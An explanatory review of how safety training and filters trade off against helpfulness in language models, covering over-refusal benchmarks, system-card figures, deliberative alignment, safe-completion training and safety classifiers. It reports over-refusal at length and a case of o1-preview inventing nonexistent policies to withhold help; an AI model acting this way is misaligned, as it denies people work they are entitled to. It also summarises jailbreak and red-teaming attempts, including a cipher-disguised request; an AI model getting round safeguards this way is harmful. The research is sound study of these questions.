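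The size of the remaining loss depends heavily on the training method and the test. Training on STAR-1's data lowered the reasoning scores of 7-billion-parameter models by 17 points when Xie and colleagues trained all the weights, by 4 points in Sun and colleagues' tests, and by 1 point in ThinkSafe's low-rank version. The researchers used different starting models and tests, and each team found that its own method best balanced safety and reasoning. Some measured losses may also reflect format or length limits. Xie and colleagues reported a MATH-500 score of 19.2 for the Qwen2.5-7B chat model, while Mou and colleagues reported 71.2.

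There is much less evidence about large models. Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The share of risky requests it identified as dangerous in its reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and the safety score of its answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and the main comparison for this model includes no mathematics or programming benchmarks.

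DeepSeek described R1's last training stage as improving helpfulness and harmlessness "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". The safety training in that stage may have done little harm to R1's reasoning partly because it added little safety. Cisco researchers reported that automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded against R1 every time. OpenAI's deliberative alignment instead trains a model to reason about written safety rules.

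Large commercial models can be safer than small open ones. Latif and colleagues found that three of them gave unsafe answers to 2.5–5.5% of harmful requests, compared with more than half for two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. To find out how much safety measures reduced the commercial models' reasoning ability, we would need their developers to publish scores for helpful-only versions.

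## Have newer models stopped refusing harmless requests?

Several of the repaired reasoning models refused more harmless requests than before. But researchers have measured over-refusal since 2023, and the newest commercial models refuse far fewer harmless requests than the chatbots of that year. The drop came partly from models that are better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, and partly from models that refuse less of everything, including requests they should refuse.

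### The first measurements

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, 25 of each of ten kinds. Some use a word with two meanings, like the programmer's question about killing a Python process. Others put a violent act in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft, or ask for private details about a fictional character. The researchers changed a few words in the harmless questions to make 200 dangerous ones, such as how to kill a person. Without the dangerous questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

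The researchers read every answer themselves and counted partial refusals separately, since a model may first object to "killing time" and then suggest ways to pass it. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions given to a model.

| Model | Harmless questions refused (fully + partly) | Dangerous questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% + 21.6% | 0% |
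| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% + 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2.0% | 0.5% |

Mistral's safety prompt made the model much safer but also made it refuse more harmless questions. Llama 2 seems to have avoided this trade-off. Removing its system prompt cut full refusals of harmless questions by more than half, and the model still fully answered none of the 200 dangerous ones. Meta dropped the prompt after this and other criticism. But the test may have been too easy to detect some loss of safety, because the dangerous questions were blunt single sentences with no jailbreak attempt. Zero failures in 200 is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

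Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to words instead of meanings. With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions whose setting made them safe, including one about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. The researchers suspect that words like "killing" rarely appeared in a harmless sense in its safety training data, though they couldn't check because Meta hasn't published the data. If they are right, better training examples could remove these refusals without making the model less safe.

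Other refusals may be harder to remove. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues point out that a developer might want some refusals of this sort. If a model will describe anything in a story, an attacker can get harmful content by asking for it as fiction.

### Cautious models refused more of everything

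XSTest soon became too easy. By 2024, Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version could answer nearly all of its harmless questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, therefore used language models to write a much larger test:

1. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
2. Mixtral then rewrote each request as five harmless ones that still sounded dangerous.
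3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each new request was safe. If they voted against one, a Mistral model answered it, and the researchers kept the request if the judges considered the answer safe.

This produced 80,000 prompts that the judges passed as harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of them are harmful, because although the judges wrongly passed 16% of the harmful prompts in an expert-labelled sample, few of the rewritten prompts were harmful to begin with. They also collected about 1,000 hard prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, and 600 harmful prompts.

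One study ranked 32 models by how many harmful prompts they refused, and again by how many hard harmless prompts they refused. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most models that refused many harmful prompts also refused many harmless requests.

Al Hasan and Biswas later found a near-zero correlation, but they studied different models and measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model can respond to a harmful request without refusing and without giving dangerous help. The 0.89 correlation therefore mainly reflects a model's general tendency to refuse, whether or not the request is harmful.

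In three model families, refusals of the hard harmless prompts changed sharply between releases, and refusals of harmful prompts moved in the same direction:

| Family | Hard harmless prompts refused, older to newer | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% (March 2023), 38.4% (June 2023), 12.7% (January 2024) | Refused fewer, down to 62% |
| Llama, 70B version | 96.0% (Llama 2), 37.7% (Llama 3), 3.0% (Llama 3.1) | Refused fewer |
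| Gemini Pro | 9.7% (version 1.0), 88.0% (version 1.5) | Refused many more |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama became less cautious in general, while Gemini became more cautious. GPT-4 was an exception. Its January 2024 version refused 12.1% of the hard harmless prompts, about the same as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it refused many more of the harmful ones. It was safer at about the same rate of over-refusal, which suggests that the trade-off between safety and over-refusal had improved.

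The hard set exaggerates progress because it consists of prompts that leading models had already refused. A later model that refused the same number of prompts, but different ones, would seem to have improved. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard prompts but 73% of the full set.

They also gave four models a system prompt asking them to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of harmless prompts rose far more for each point of increase in its refusals of harmful ones, so how often a model refuses harmless requests depends on how well it distinguishes the two kinds, as well as on how cautious its developer wants it to be.

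### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic reported that its Claude 3 models refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors. Cui and colleagues found that they still refused far more than rival models. The largest version refused 91.0% of the hard prompts, compared with 12.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. Refusals fell more with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 43.8% of the same prompts.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document of test results, with each new model. The *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Opus 5 (2026) both report tests on harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same sensitive topics. Lower figures are better in both columns. The July figures are for models without a system prompt.

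| Test | Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, standard | Sonnet 4.5 | 2.05% | 0.09% |
| February 2026, standard | Opus 4.5 | 0.31% | 0.83% |
| February 2026, standard | Opus 4.6 | 0.36% | 0.68% |
| February 2026, harder | Sonnet 4.5 | 1.60% | 8.50% |
| February 2026, harder | Opus 4.5 | 0.72% | 0.83% |
| February 2026, harder | Opus 4.6 | 0.82% | 0.04% |
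| July 2026, standard | Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| July 2026, standard | Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% |
| July 2026, standard | Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| July 2026, standard | Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% |

Results from the two cards can't be compared directly because the cards have no model in common and Anthropic changed the test between them. Anthropic had just added prompts in Hindi and questions about powerful explosives to the February version, and the July version covers 16 policy areas instead of 15. Opus 4.8's higher rate of unsafe answers therefore doesn't show that Claude became seven times more dangerous in three months. For the same reason, the fall in over-refusal from 0.68% for Opus 4.6 to 0.09% for Opus 5 isn't a reliable measure of progress.

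On the standard February test, Opus 4.5 refused about nine times as many harmless requests as Sonnet 4.5 and gave far fewer unsafe answers. On that test alone, Opus 4.5 seems to make the usual trade of usefulness for safety. But on the harder test, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the harmless prompts, ten times as many as Opus 4.5, and was also less safe. Anthropic generated 140,000 prompts in English for the harder test, making the harmful ones less explicit and adding long justifications to the harmless ones.

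Anthropic traces the difference to how the models treat background information. In one example, a medical student describes a hospital placement at length and then asks about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the detail as a sign of deception and refused, while Opus 4.6 answered. The standard test's questions were too short to expose this weakness, so Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.09% made it look much less prone to over-refusal than it was.

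Opus 4.6 then nearly eliminated over-refusal on the harder test. It refused 79 fewer of every 10,000 harmless requests than Opus 4.5 did, but gave 10 more unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful requests. The increase in unsafe answers is statistically significant, though Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in the answers. The gain was also uneven across languages. On the standard test, Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of harmless requests in English, 1.09% in Arabic and 1.06% in Hindi.

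Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 refused 26 fewer harmless requests in 10,000 but gave 112 more unsafe answers. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did worse than Opus 4.8 on both measures.

The July card includes results with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. With that prompt, Opus 5's unsafe answers fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. Sonnet 5 became the model with the fewest unsafe answers in the comparison, at 0.80%, and the most refusals of harmless requests, at 1.54%. The website runs Opus 5 only with reasoning switched on, while the other figures combine both settings, so the prompt may not account for the whole change. The trade-off that Röttger and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B still exists in these models, though the numbers are much smaller.

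These figures exclude requests that separate safety classifiers block, so Fable 5's users may see more refusals than its 0.01% rate suggests. Refusal counts also leave out milder problems, such as dismissive or discouraging replies. On its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises its test results, Anthropic (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 gave such replies more often than Sonnet 4.6, although the two over-refused about equally often.

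### Eight releases under the same attacks

An outside study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), tested whether safety fell as models refused less. The researchers had 26 professional testers write 726 prompts designed to make models misbehave, half of which included images. They sent the prompts to four models and later to the models' four successors. Annotators rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) and marked flat refusals, such as "I can't help with that". The percentages below are shares of all ratings, calculated from the study's published counts.

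| Older and newer model | Flat refusals | Rated harmful to any degree | Rated moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

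Ford and colleagues conclude that GPT and Claude became easier to attack. The evidence is fairly consistent for Claude, since flat refusals fell and harmful answers rose on both measures. GPT-5 almost stopped giving flat refusals too, but harmless answers that engaged with the prompt replaced most of them. Answers rated mildly harmful became more common, while those rated moderately harmful or worse became less common. A developer worried mainly about serious harm could reasonably call GPT-5 the safer model.

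The increase in mild harm is also the least certain result. Annotators disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful. Different people rated the two generations of models, so a stricter second group could explain part of the increase. Some attack success rates in the paper's main text differ from those in its appendix. For GPT-4o on text-only prompts, the main text gives 4.3% and the appendix gives 30%.

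All 726 prompts were attacks, so the study doesn't measure over-refusal directly. But it does show that harm can fall without refusals rising. Pixtral became less harmful while refusing slightly less, though it remained the most harmful of the four families. Qwen also became less harmful, but it refused more.

### Better judgement or less caution?

Over-refusal fell in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, but largely through a trade-off that made the models less safe. The same was true, on a much smaller scale, of the fall from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. GPT-4 improved on the last GPT-3.5 Turbo without this trade-off, and Opus 4.6 came close to doing the same on the harder February test.

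The clearest recent case of models improving at both refusing harmful requests and helping with permitted ones comes from a test of coding agents, which are models that write and run code on their own. Anthropic gave its small Haiku models 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each request ten times. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the harmful requests and helped with 88.7% of the permitted ones. Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, refused 84.3% and helped with 98.9%. The result is informative because Haiku 4.5 had plenty of room to improve on both halves of the test.

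Many other tests are now too easy to reveal a difference in safety between models. In the July card's test of single requests about child safety, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both responded safely to every harmful request, while Opus 5 refused 0.15% of harmless ones, down from 0.44% for Opus 4.8. In longer conversations, where a simulated user works gradually towards something harmful, Opus 4.8 behaved appropriately 89% of the time and Opus 5 86%. That gap is within the margin of error, so even this harder test doesn't show whether safety fell along with refusals.

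Reducing needless refusals can still be worthwhile even if it adds some unsafe answers. Suppose that one in every 1,000 sensitive requests is harmful, a figure invented for illustration. At the July card's rates, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 would then prevent about 2,600 needless refusals per million requests and add about 11 unsafe answers. Anthropic attributes most of the extra unsafe answers to too much detail about illegal drugs and disordered eating. Eleven more answers about how to make a pathogen spread would be much worse, even though the overall percentages would be the same.

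## Can a model become safer and more helpful on ambiguous requests?

A few newer models refuse fewer harmless requests without giving noticeably more dangerous answers. Their developers achieved this partly by changing what safety training rewards, from refusing whatever looks dangerous to giving as much help as is safe. The hardest cases are dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In a controlled experiment on such requests, OpenAI made a model both safer and slightly more helpful, although the experiment's measure of helpfulness misses one kind of loss.

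### Why refusal training teaches surface cues

In ordinary safety training, the example answers to harmful requests tend to open with a similar sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A model may learn to produce that sentence in response to words like "kill" rather than to real danger, as Röttger and colleagues suspected but couldn't check.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the idea by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests. Every example answer explained what was wrong with the request, but only the answers to requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot", also opened with a refusal sentence. The researchers then asked the model 50 harmless questions containing that word. Adding the refusal sentence for "shoot" cut the share it answered from 88% to 72%. The share also fell for "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal",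 though some of the drops were small (three questions for "kill"), and answers to "money" questions fell sharply whichever word the researchers chose.

A fixed opening can make a model less helpful even when it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%. Once a model has begun to apologise, it will probably go on to refuse, so the position of the refusal sentence also matters. The model answered 39% of these questions when the example answers began with that sentence and 60% when they ended with it.

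Relying on surface cues also makes models less safe. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe asking OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a fireworks material from a distance. The model answered fully when the request was phrased as a technical problem but refused outright when it was phrased more bluntly, although both versions asked for the same information. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports a similar weakness. In its experiments, models trained directly on refusals relied on superficial shortcuts that didn't carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

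### Teaching the model the rules

Anthropic's early RLHF assistants had learned to be evasive. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of a conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the crowdworkers' judgements of harmlessness with about ten written principles:

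1. A helpful-only model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. It then criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it, usually several times.
2. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
4. The researchers combine these choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, and the rest works as in RLHF.

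The resulting assistant explains its objections instead of changing the subject. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers rated it less harmful than models trained with human feedback on harmlessness. This was an early sign that a model could be harmless without being evasive, but the comparison somewhat favours the new method. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the older models had learned from people who rewarded evasion.

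In Constitutional AI, the principles determine which answers the model learns from, but the model has to infer the rules from those answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this leaves models with a poor sense of where the boundary lies. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and later reasoning models, teaches the text of the rules directly:

1. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
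2. It then gives the model sensitive requests together with the relevant safety rules. The model writes out reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer, and a second model that also has the rules filters out bad examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. In reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the rules.

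People write the rules but none of the example answers. In one demonstration, a user disguised a request for untraceable payments with a simple letter-substitution cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. The cipher left no alarming words in the prompt, so a model that reacted only to such words would have had nothing to react to. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, recognised the trick and compared the request with its rules before refusing.

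In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Higher figures are better throughout.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, harder set | 71.3% | 92.0% |
| Toxic conversations from real users handled safely | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, standard set | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 92.4% | 94.0% |
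| Harmful requests with images handled safely | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

OpenAI also reports a large improvement on StrongREJECT, which measures safety against the most effective tenth of a set of known jailbreaks. On text, o1 therefore resisted jailbreaks much better and refused slightly fewer harmless requests, about four fewer of the 250 on XSTest. On requests with images, o1 stopped refusing nearly half of the harmless ones, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 4%. A developer might well accept that trade.

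The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much deliberative alignment contributed. Progress also wasn't steady, since an earlier version, o1-preview, did better than the finished o1 on both the harder set (93.4%) and XSTest (97.6%).

A model that reasons about rules can also over-refuse in a new way, by inventing a rule and obeying it. OpenAI screened about 100,000 of o1-preview's answers for deception and found 91 in which the model withheld information because of a policy that didn't exist. In a published example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application because it concluded that this would be academic cheating.

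*On Deliberative Alignment*, an essay about OpenAI's method, calls the early results excellent but points out that the jailbreaks in the tests were designed for models that don't reason about rules, so attackers may find new ones that exploit the reasoning. It also notes that o1 did somewhat better when it used more computation, so part of the burden of safety has shifted to computing.

The method may also depend on a capable model. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* tested it on open models with weaker reasoning and found that detailed written rules made them less helpful without consistently making them less harmful. Training on example cases with simpler rules worked better.

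### Rewarding a safe partial answer

Deliberative alignment still trained the model to choose between complying and refusing. That choice suits a request for a bomb recipe but not a virology question that the model could safely answer in general terms. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore changed the question from whether the request is acceptable to whether the answer is. In their method, safe-completion training, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of response:

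- *Direct answer*: the model answers a harmless request in full.
- *Safe completion*: if the rules restrict the subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out instructions that someone could act on.
- *Refusal with redirection*: if even a partial answer would be unsafe, the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

Reinforcement learning then refines the choice. One reward model gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the rules. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is their product:

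r = h × s

With invented scores, four possible answers to a dual-use request might compare like this:

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Nearly full answer with a mild violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can compensate for a seriously unsafe answer. If OpenAI added them instead, the dangerous answer would score 1.0, almost as high as the bare refusal at 1.1. But helpfulness can still outweigh a mild violation when the scores are multiplied. In this example, breaking the rules a little scores slightly higher than following them, so the method depends on how severely the safety model scores mild violations.

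OpenAI changed its rules at the same time. The old rules on crime required the model to refuse any request that resembled one for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new rules, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can describe in general terms how car thieves work, but it must refuse if the user says they intend to do harm.

### Did safety and helpfulness both improve?

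Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each prompt from each model. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and judged whether each answer was safe. It rated only the safe answers for helpfulness, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a complete answer.

The first comparison used two models built in the same way except for their safety training. One learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The results for the safe-completion model varied with the type of request:

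- On benign requests, it was about equally safe and slightly more helpful.
- On dual-use requests, it was safer and slightly more helpful.
- On malicious requests, it was about equally safe overall, though slightly worse on those about crime. Its helpfulness was more than one point higher on the four-point scale.

The result for dual-use requests matters most, because safety and helpfulness rose together and the matched design rules out most other explanations. The larger gain on malicious requests is easier to achieve, because a model gains a point on this scale by adding safety advice to a bare refusal, even though the user still doesn't get what they asked for.

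The second comparison was between the released models o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful on all three types of request. Its safety was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But GPT-5 Thinking was also newer, more capable and trained on different data, so these gains can't be credited to safe completion alone.

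The safe-completion models' unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a grading model judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models in the matched pair were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

Since OpenAI's own models did the grading, the researchers also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. These reviewers didn't see OpenAI's rules, so the change in the rules can't have affected how they defined safety. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for its matched counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the counterpart's 30%, and the rest were ties. When they compared GPT-5 with o3, they rated 90% of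 GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%.

The matched pair shows that one safety method costs less than another. It doesn't show a negative safety cost, because neither model was helpful-only.

### Changing the examples

Smaller developers can also reduce over-refusal without written policies or a reasoning model. Kim and Kim deleted the refusal sentence from the example safety answers and kept the explanation. They fine-tuned each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, with different versions of the safety answers. In the "specific explanation" version, the answer names the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of calling it "this kind of behaviour". Each table cell gives results on two test sets.

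| Model and safety answers | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal and explanation | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, specific explanation | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal and explanation | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |
| Mistral-7B, specific explanation | 6%, 8% | 83%, 85% |

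Removing the refusal sentence was a simple change, but it greatly improved the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The models became much more helpful. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, though the models did answer slightly more of the direct harmful requests, especially Mistral. On four sets of harder prompts, including jailbreaks, the change made almost no difference. Average scores on general ability tests changed by less than a point.

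Developers can also train a model on correct answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, but it may still refuse such requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients, the calculations that determine how each training example changes the model's weights. Refusals are so repetitive that harmful examples all change the weights in similar ways, and these changes add up, while harmless examples change the weights in more varied ways. The combined change from the harmful examples also resembles the change that would teach the model to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so training it to refuse harmful requests makes these mistaken refusals more likely too.

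Their method, GOAL, works much like the correction in SAVeR², which removed the part of a safety update that conflicted with reasoning. GOAL finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the gradient g of each harmless lookalike:

new g = g − Pg

Here Pg is the part of g that lies along those ten directions. GOAL leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, since weakening them could make the model less safe. It also trains the model to represent harmful requests and harmless lookalikes more distinctly in its last layer, because Chen and colleagues had found that the two became harder to tell apart in the later layers.

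On Llama-2-7B, GOAL raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that the model answered from 26% to 77%. The model's safety score stayed at 96% on one test and fell from 99.8% to 98.6% on another, and its general ability barely changed. However, plain fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, including 100 harmless prompts that look harmful, raised the share to 66%, so most of the improvement came from better examples.

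GOAL itself made more difference on Gemma-7B. Plain fine-tuning lowered the share of hard prompts the model answered from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70% and improved both safety scores. Chen and colleagues tested only older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the method may matter less for newer ones.

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are harder to collect in languages other than English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, generate them from templates. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance. It then translates the template and fills the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms, including local ones. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one in nearly the same wording, so the model can't tell them apart by sentence structure. From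 2,500 English requests, the researchers produced training data in 44 languages.

They first fine-tuned models on this data, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers the models wrote themselves. The table gives results before and after both stages. The first two columns come from a test in 60 languages, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K score |
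|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, while Olmo became safer largely by refusing more. The second stage affected how often models refused harmless requests. After fine-tuning alone, Llama refused 14.1% of them and Olmo 28.4%. These refusal figures may be too high, because human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

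All four models got worse at mathematics, so even in the Apertus models, part of the drawback of safety training shifted from refusals to weaker mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning changed the weights too aggressively and that the ordinary instructions in the mix were poor. If so, some methods that reduce forgetting might restore the lost ability.

### What a partial answer costs an expert

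A partial answer can still fail someone with a legitimate need. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the technical version of the fireworks question, it withheld all currents, battery types and resistances. It recommended the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and gave a circuit formula without numbers. Safe completion made the model less helpful to a licensed technician preparing a display, who would have got the full calculation from o3.

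The helpfulness ratings don't capture this loss, because they leave out unsafe answers. Suppose ten experts send legitimate dual-use requests. The old model gives complete answers to four of them, which the grader marks unsafe, and safe answers to the other six, with an average rating of 3.0. The new model gives safe answers to all ten, with an average of 3.1, so reported helpfulness rises. But if the four complete answers had been included and rated 4, the old average would have been 3.4, so the experts as a group are worse off with the new model.

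Yuan and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a developer who relies on refusals has to either block whole subjects or risk giving out dangerous detail. An expert whose question would have been refused gains from a partial answer, and o3 did refuse the blunter version of the fireworks question. The human comparison also supports them, since reviewers judged the helpfulness of every answer, including unsafe ones, and still favoured safe completion. But those reviewers were general knowledge workers, who may not notice omissions that would matter to a specialist, and their result combines dual-use, benign and malicious requests.

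An expert loses little when the model leaves out figures they can find in a data sheet, but much more when it leaves out a dangerous detail that they need and can't easily get elsewhere. The model can't solve that problem by judging the wording of requests better, because an attacker can claim to be a security researcher or a student and send exactly the same request.

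## Do the costs of safety filters return as models become more dangerous?

Once a model is capable enough to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, developers stop relying only on its refusals and add safety classifiers, which check requests and answers separately from the model. Anthropic has published figures on its classifiers since January 2025. Their cost nearly disappeared within a year, then returned in June 2026 with a more dangerous model. It has since fallen again for most users, but much less for professional biologists and people who test computer security.

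### The first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. They concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less dangerous.

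Their system uses two language models fine-tuned as classifiers. One reads the request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users therefore don't have to wait for a filter to read the whole answer before they see any of it.

The researchers wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, for what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A helpful-only model then wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers had them translated and rephrased for variety. Listing the permitted subjects was essential for limiting over-refusal, presumably because a classifier trained only on examples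 of dangerous chemistry would block harmless chemistry too.

Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype safety filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype refused far more requests than later versions because the researchers had prioritized resistance to jailbreaks.

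The improved filter, which covered chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, while the model alone stopped 14%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic on claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation for each answer. The added computation is more than twice the 10% that Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier thought could be prohibitive in a competitive market.

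### How the second version became cheaper

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a replacement. The first change was to the output classifier, which had read each answer without the request and could miss answers that look harmless on their own. The new *exchange classifier* reads both together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

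To save money, the researchers stopped running the larger classifier on every exchange. A smaller model, which costs about a third as much, now checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the larger one. The smaller model can flag exchanges on weak evidence because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, using it alone on 1,000 exchanges costs 1,000 units. Adding the smaller model reduces the total to 433 units, with 333 for the first check and 100 for the second.

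Cunningham and colleagues report a bigger saving, a factor of 5.4, because a newer large classifier and more efficient software had already cut its cost by a factor of three. (Multiplying the two savings gives about 6.9, so one of them must have been smaller in the combined system.)

The largest saving came from probes. While a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a probability of harm:

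p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

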